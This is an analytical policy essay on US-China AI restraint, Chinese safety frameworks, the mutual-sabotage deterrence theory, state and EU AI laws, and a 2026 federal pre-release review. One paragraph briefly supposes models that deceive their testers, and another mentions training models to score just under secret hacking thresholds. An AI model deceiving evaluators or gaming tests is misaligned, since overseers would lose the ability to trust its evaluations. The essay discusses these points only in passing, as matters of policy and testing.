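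An investigator would learn more from a breach, but outsiders would struggle to notice one. Nobody can photograph the software that connects a warning radar to a missile, and neither government offered to let the other inspect its software. This evidence suggests that the policy reflected interests that happened to coincide when the leaders announced it.

The announcement may still have made a difference. Suppose each government prefers human control as long as the other keeps it, but would automate if it believed its rival had done so and could now strike faster. In this situation, known as a stag hunt, a public statement by both leaders gives each side more reason to expect the other to hold back. The restraint would then depend on expectations in a crisis, though not in ordinary times. MacCarthy and Schonander don't consider this possibility, and it remains a guess because neither government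 has said what it would do if the other automated.

They recommend the 2024 statement as a model for future understandings. They also take up Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment's idea of "parallel" action, in which the two countries share methods and each adopts what it finds useful. Neither would adopt a safety measure only because the other did, and the talks should not aim at a treaty "or even shared norms". Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks they should produce agreements that constrain Chinese AI and, more modestly, American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for agreed red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft.

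Parallel action is more durable because it works even when the two sides distrust each other. If a Chinese laboratory learns a better way to test whether a model can help make a virus, it gains from using the test whatever Americans do. But parallel action can't produce measures that are worth taking only if the rival takes them too, such as slowing development. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this limit for now because they think the two governments trust each other too little to bargain.

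The military understanding that Bessent described would be a harder test of restraint. Human control over a nuclear launch adds only seconds to a decision that leaders want to make themselves. In a drone fight or an exchange of cyberattacks, waiting for a person could mean losing, so each side would have a strong reason to drop the rule if it thought the other had. How much the rule restrains either side also depends on what counts as a "major" operation.

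### What each side puts up with

The United States and China tolerate some of each other's conduct without any agreement to do so. During the Cold War, Soviet leaders tolerated reconnaissance satellites for years before signing any agreement about them. Silence alone doesn't show acceptance, however. A government may also keep quiet because it can't stop the conduct, hasn't noticed it, or wants a summit to go well.

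Espionage is a good example of the last of these. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said that Trump and Xi did not discuss the allegations. But three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. The American government prosecutes individual spies, but it doesn't treat Chinese spying as a reason to break off talks. Each government seems to have a stable expectation that the other will keep spying, though it doesn't consent to it.

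A rival can learn from a satellite photograph of a data centre how much its owner has built, but a thief who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, and with it perhaps years of research. The tolerance states developed for satellite surveillance is therefore a poor guide to how they will treat AI espionage.

American companies and the US government have both publicly accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. This is far cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Huxiu reported that on 8 September three US government bodies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American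 models. China replied to the accusation but still sent He Lifeng to New York twelve days later.

That sequence shows that both governments can keep a dispute separate from safety talks, but not that Washington accepts copying. A company can block suspicious accounts but can't easily tell a distiller from a legitimate heavy user, so some copying will continue whether or not anyone tolerates it.

American tolerance of Chinese open models is more deliberate. Almost all leading Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and modify them. Washington could forbid American companies to use them but has not imposed a general ban. Huxiu cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many different models. In September 2025, American models handled 76 percent of the traffic there. A year later, Chinese models handled about three times as much as American ones. OpenRouter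 attracts price-conscious customers, so the shift in the whole market is probably smaller.

Self-interest explains most of this. American firms save money by using Chinese models, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value". A ban on downloads would also be hard to enforce once copies were circulating. The administration still criticizes the models it tolerates, and in November Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using the safety talks to press China to close its models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry.

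The strongest American models are not open, so China lacks the access to them that Americans have to open Chinese models. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and a related model, though it later lifted the controls on the related model. Nobody in Beijing has made the release of open Chinese models conditional on American companies doing the same. Chinese developers benefit from releasing them anyway, because a free model is a quick way to win users abroad.

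The Chinese and American governments come closest to mutual tolerance in allowing contact between researchers. Both could stop most of it by refusing visas and forbidding travel, but both have let a good deal of it continue. Chinese and American scientists have signed joint statements on AI dangers through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. Yuyuan Tantian consulted participants in unofficial talks between the two countries. It also consulted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could try cooperation before Washington did.

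The tolerance has limits. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing that they would reveal secrets or that the Americans would detain them. Each government seems to permit conversations when it expects to learn more than it reveals. Testing whether either government permits them because the other does would require seeing how one responded after the other cut them off.

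### Safety frameworks in China

Chinese companies have made safety promises like those of their American rivals, but they have published fewer detailed frameworks. Three of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments are Chinese: Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. None of them was among the twelve companies that, by METR's count, had published a framework by the end of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's index gave each of the three Chinese developers it covers a D- or an F for its framework.

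In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about their safety work. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment found that these commitments had much in common with the Seoul commitments.

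In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, published the most detailed Chinese framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets two kinds of threshold for each danger. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a red line should not be developed further or released until its developer has reduced the risk. The dangers include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and are similar to those in American frameworks.

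The laboratory applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models in a companion report. The report found that none crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. American developers mostly leave such comparisons to outside evaluators. But Shanghai AI Laboratory has less at stake commercially than DeepSeek or Alibaba, and its framework doesn't bind either company.

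Rivalry does not explain these documents well. If Chinese companies had been matching their competitors, they would have published frameworks soon after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. The Chinese commitments also contain nothing like the American competitor clauses.

Beijing's influence is easier to see. The AI Industry Alliance works closely with the state, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has government backing. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to submit many public chatbots to a security assessment before launch. The assessment deals largely with political content and other harms to the public, but it also gives companies less reason to publish voluntary policies, because the regulator they must satisfy already sees their test results. In September 2025, Chinese authorities published a second version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which covers loss of control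 and the misuse of AI to make weapons. Companies may follow the framework without communicating with their competitors.

Shared science probably explains why the contents look so similar. Researchers in Shanghai and San Francisco read the same papers and test models for many of the same abilities. If a new method shows that a model can deceive its testers, both groups have reason to use it. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend this kind of parallel action, and it may have spread more good practice between the two countries than any unwritten bargain. But a company that adopts a test because the science is good can still ignore the result when a delay would be expensive.

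### Deterrence through fear of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the United States and China already restrain each other through fear, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

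Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would have reason to fear both outcomes, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because each government can foresee this, an aggressive bid for dominance looks futile. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the situation to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because neither could survive the other's retaliation. In their view the arrangement needs no treaty, but they want states to make it more stable by explaining which actions would provoke a response and by keeping data centres away from cities.

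In the repeated game, retaliation can't deter a party that expects to win a decisive advantage. MAIM addresses this weakness by having a rival punish that party before it gains the advantage. The rival therefore has to act on a prediction, and the main objections to the theory follow from this.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that red lines are harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and nobody knows which step leads to dominance. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that nuclear deterrence also worked despite considerable ambiguity, and that states can clarify their limits over time. They suggest drawing the line at any project that hands AI research over to AI, so that each generation rapidly builds the next.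 That would give rivals a focal point, but developers already use AI for much of their research, so governments would have to agree on how much automation is too much. Each government would want the limit set just beyond what its own country's developers had reached.

Detection is harder still. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's size from photographs, but they can't see what its chips are doing, and China has closed many of the public sources that help interpret the photographs. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large project involves thousands of people and is hard to keep secret from a determined intelligence service. They add that even a fair chance of sabotage may deter a government.

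An invented example shows what uncertainty does. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 large AI projects are real bids for dominance. Intelligence analysts raise the alarm over 80 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the harmless projects:

| | Projects | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real bids for dominance | 50 | 40 |
| Harmless projects | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are genuine, or about 30 percent. If sabotage always works, a government that weighs the expected harms will attack after an alarm whenever it fears a successful bid more than 3.4 times as much as the consequences of attacking (135 divided by 40). A government that thinks its survival is at stake could easily fear a bid that much. About 70 percent of its attacks would then hit harmless projects. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence works without certainty, since in this example a real bid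 is eight times as likely to provoke an attack as a harmless project. But a government that fears a successful bid enough to make its threat believable is also more likely to attack a harmless project.

Such mistakes raise concerns about escalation. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence and warn that a policy of preventive attack could itself start a war. Under nuclear deterrence, each side attacks only if the other does, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, in peacetime. Defenders of MAIM answer that the danger exists even without the theory, because a nuclear-armed government that believed it was about to lose everything would not simply wait. They argue that it is therefore better to discuss the limits beforehand.

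That reply is a good reason to study the danger, but much weaker support for the claim that fear of sabotage already holds anyone back. American developers have announced that they are working towards superintelligence, and the Trump administration describes AI as a race that the United States must win. When OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work in 2026, they cited the behaviour of their models and the need for better safeguards. Supporters of MAIM could answer that no project has yet come close enough to dominance to provoke an attack, but then the theory predicts future restraint and doesn't explain any in the present.

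Even if MAIM works, a government that holds back only because it fears sabotage is not following a tacit norm, since it would race as soon as it could protect its data centres. Deterrence also depends on the espionage that both countries prosecute, because a state that can't see into its rival's project doesn't know when to act. The incident channel could help and has few drawbacks. If a large data centre failed without explanation, its government would have to decide quickly whether the cause was an accident, a criminal or a rival state, and a trusted contact in the other capital might persuade it to wait for the engineers' report.

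## From voluntary practice to written rule

The 1972 treaty in which American and Soviet negotiators protected each other's satellites formalized what both governments had been doing for about a decade. AI safety practices might develop the same way, with companies and states trying out a practice before making it binding. But a voluntary practice can also make a written rule look unnecessary.

### Three ways a habit can affect the law

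| Effect of informal practice | Evidence it predicts |
|---|---|
| It prepares the way | Laws copy terms that companies already use, and companies that already comply accept them |
| It replaces written rules | Governments cite the practice as a reason not to legislate, and it holds up for years without a law |
| It delays written rules | Promises multiply while bills stall, and a law arrives only after a failure the promises should have prevented |

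Replacement and delay look the same until something goes wrong.

Lipson's *Why are some international agreements informal?* explains why states might choose informality. It lets them avoid a visible pledge, skip ratification, act quickly, and change or drop the terms later. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis informally. A government that chose informality for these reasons has little reason to formalize the agreement later, so Lipson's account fits informal agreements that replace formal ones better than those that prepare for them. Koremenos (2014) cautions that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested his claims.

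In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson uses the last years of the Bretton Woods monetary system as an example of a tacit agreement. The United States still promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold, although it no longer had enough gold to pay everyone. The main central banks mostly refrained from asking for it, which kept the promise in place until President Richard Nixon ended it in 1971. The talks on a new system that followed failed, so the tacit agreement looks more like a delay than a step toward a written rule.

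Writing down an understanding doesn't always strengthen it. In the same month as the satellite clause, Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement, an attempt to set rules for superpower rivalry. The agreement was vague and wrongly implied that Washington accepted the Soviet view of competition in other regions. The satellite negotiators had an easier job because they could describe something both sides already did.

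*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives a more hopeful account. Campaigners persuade a few states to adopt a norm, others imitate them once enough have joined, and eventually people take the norm for granted. The tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm, and many norms never reach it. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its first twenty countries, and then some 48 more adopted it in twenty years. Written international rules usually help a norm reach the tipping point by settling what counts as a violation, but suffrage spread without them.

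By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that had promised safety frameworks had published one, well over a third. But the one-third figure is based on states, and Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a shared judgement about proper conduct. A company can copy a rival's document without sharing that judgement. They suggest looking for evidence of a norm in the excuses made for departing from it. The United States explained why it still needed land mines in Korea, which showed that it recognised a norm against them. Google and OpenAI likewise made excuses for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 without the usual safety reports. They would not have needed excuses if nobody had expected the reports, though their critics included journalists as well as rivals.

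### How company frameworks entered the law

California's SB 1047 would have required frontier AI developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report on new models. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden companies to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to replace most of the text, including the ban, with language from California's law.

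In both states, most of the duties that became law were things leading companies already did. This fits the idea that voluntary practice helps bring about written rules, but lobbying would produce the same pattern, since companies fight hardest against duties that would impose new burdens on them.

The EU, by contrast, set the legal duty before working out the details. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice came a year later and borrowed from company frameworks to specify what that duty involved.

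| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies | Signatories with models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What copies existing practice | Publishing a framework and a report with each new frontier model | The same | Writing a framework and testing for dangerous capabilities |
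| What goes further | Reporting serious incidents to the state within 15 days, summarising risks from internal use, protecting whistleblowers | Reporting incidents within 72 hours, to a new state office | Sending regulators a safety report before release, and normally using outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
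| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

Signing the European code is optional. Meta refused, so it has to show regulators in some other way that it complies with the Act. The American laws may prove temporary. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would suspend certain state AI laws for a time.

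The compute thresholds may already be out of date. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Anthropic counts operations as the law does, SB 53 doesn't require a report on those models, but Anthropic still publishes system cards for them, following the voluntary practice that the law copied.

### What changes when a promise becomes a duty

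SB 53 lets California's attorney general fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A company with yearly revenue of $30 billion takes in that much in under 18 minutes, and the European maximum for the same company would be $900 million. If the state finds that a company broke the law, the damage to its reputation might hurt it more than the fine.

The law also makes people read frameworks more closely. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if such a model could also act on its own for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Before SB 53, this dispute would have been about whether OpenAI had kept its word, but now the interpretation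 of OpenAI's own framework can decide whether it broke the law.

A company in that position has reason to promise less. Suppose a developer called Alder promises eight weeks of testing and does it for nine launches out of ten, but cuts the tenth to two weeks, for an average of 7.4. If the law punishes the tenth launch, Alder's lawyers may advise it to promise two weeks and test for longer when it can. Birch, a careless rival, tests for one week. SB 53 would require Birch to publish its one-week testing period and keep to it, but not to test for longer.

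A law could instead require at least four weeks, which would improve Birch's figure by three weeks. If Alder carried on as before, the two companies' average would rise from 4.2 weeks to 5.7, but if Alder cut back to the minimum, the average would fall to 4. A legal minimum therefore helps most when careful companies have some other reason to stay above it.

There is some evidence that companies now separate their legal duties from their ambitions. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary document that could go beyond the law. OpenAI published its own compliance document in May 2026. If the compliance document is the one with legal force, a company can weaken its voluntary policy with less legal risk. Anthropic removed its promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy two months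 after separating the two documents, but it gave other reasons. The documents don't show any commitment moving from one category, voluntary or required, to the other.

### Early access without published terms

The federal government took a less open route. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order does not limit how long the public must wait after that, and it states that it creates no licensing requirement. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial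 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch of the model.

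Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. In its view, OpenAI agreed to wait because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, and the July clearance completed a pattern in which companies ask and officials permit. The centre leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion in June. A White House official denied it, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

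The administration may instead have been punishing one company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* connects the action against Anthropic to the company's feud with the government over military uses of Claude. But OpenAI had no such feud, and *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats the delay of GPT-5.6 as the sign that a general policy was emerging. The licensing argument is persuasive for the summer of 2026, though it rests on two cases. A better test would be a company releasing a qualifying model without offering access first. If the company faced no consequences, the framework would be as voluntary as the order says.

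An informal request has legal advantages for a government because courts have nothing to block if a company agrees to wait. An article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without a basis in statute, and the order names no such statute.

Officials settled the framework's details with companies at the White House in early August but did not publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and that a person familiar with it said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Open models appear to fall outside the framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that, after a lawsuit, the government said in October that it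 would withhold all 30 of its records on the subject, including the seven-page framework. It is also uncertain who runs the reviews. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report to it informally.

The companies in the briefing may share common knowledge of the terms, but other developers do not. Suppose Birch launches a powerful model without a visible wait. The model may have fallen below the classified threshold, the government may have cleared it quietly, or Birch may have ignored the framework. Alder, which held its own model back for a month, can't tell which. If it assumes Birch ignored the framework, it has less reason to wait next time. Foreign governments are in a similar position. Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops companies from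 sharing models with other countries' governments.

Secrecy did less damage to the rule protecting satellites, because the 1972 treaty was public and only the equipment was secret. In 2026, the public can see that a model's launch is late, but few people can read the rule behind the delay. There is a good case for keeping the hacking tests secret, because developers could otherwise train a model to score just under the threshold. That risk doesn't justify hiding how long a review may last or how a company can appeal.

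The framework could still lead to a law. The law firm Skadden writes in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that it could provide a foundation for stronger federal oversight. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, calls the order the scaffolding of a workable system and regrets that it isn't mandatory. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give oversight to a civilian-led body. But a statute would limit what officials can demand, so an administration that can get what it wants by asking has less reason to want one.

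### Treaty first or small groups first

Proposals for international rules also disagree about what should come first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take around four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a small hidden cluster could not do much harm quickly.

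The best argument for starting with a treaty is that a halt can't be introduced gradually. Scher and his co-authors estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. Rivals also couldn't tell from outside whether a country was keeping to such a limit. Satellites can photograph Huawei's data centre at Horinger, but it has about 5,000 times as much compute as the treaty would allow outside monitored sites. Finding an illegal cluster of 20 chips would take inspectors and records of chip sales, which states have to negotiate. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that inspectors also need a clear rule to check against.

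The effort of making a treaty may itself be useful. Verdier, in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, argues that joining an informal arrangement takes too little effort to prove a state's intentions, since a government that plans to cheat can join as easily as one that means to cooperate. Ratification is slow and politically difficult, so it gives other states some evidence that a government means to cooperate.

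Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building up to an agreement instead. Governments would start with duties they were already imposing, such as reporting large training runs and sharing test results. Allied safety institutes would make these rules consistent, and an international agency could then monitor compliance. Eventually, only countries that met the agency's standards could import advanced chips.

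The case for this approach is that negotiators can't write a good rule about something nobody has learned to define or measure. The American and Chinese governments set up a channel for AI incidents in September 2026 without defining an incident. A few countries that trust each other could work out a definition, use it for a year, and correct it before offering it to anyone else. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes a similar route in which "smaller, informal, and like-minded groups" settle norms first. Chesterman objects that the world may not have time for this.

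Informal progress is also easy to reverse. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that the first steps had already been taken. Four months later, Trump revoked the executive order that required American companies to report large training runs. Chesterman notes that by 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed their safety institutes, and that year's international summit had dropped "safety" from its title.

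Small groups of states can also write treaties. The political scientist Petrova finds that the bans on land mines and cluster munitions spread quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed them. A similar coalition might stigmatize some uses of AI, but it could not halt frontier development, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, these two states are critical, meaning that the norm can't achieve its purpose without them.

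Chesterman thinks it usually takes a crisis to create a major international institution, as the Second World War led to the United Nations. If he is right, informal work matters mainly because it determines what governments have ready when the crisis comes. Starting informally makes sense for incident reports and model tests, because a country gains from doing them well even if its rivals don't. But the first country to halt training alone would give up its lead, so a halt can't begin as an informal practice, and the draft treaty has to come first.
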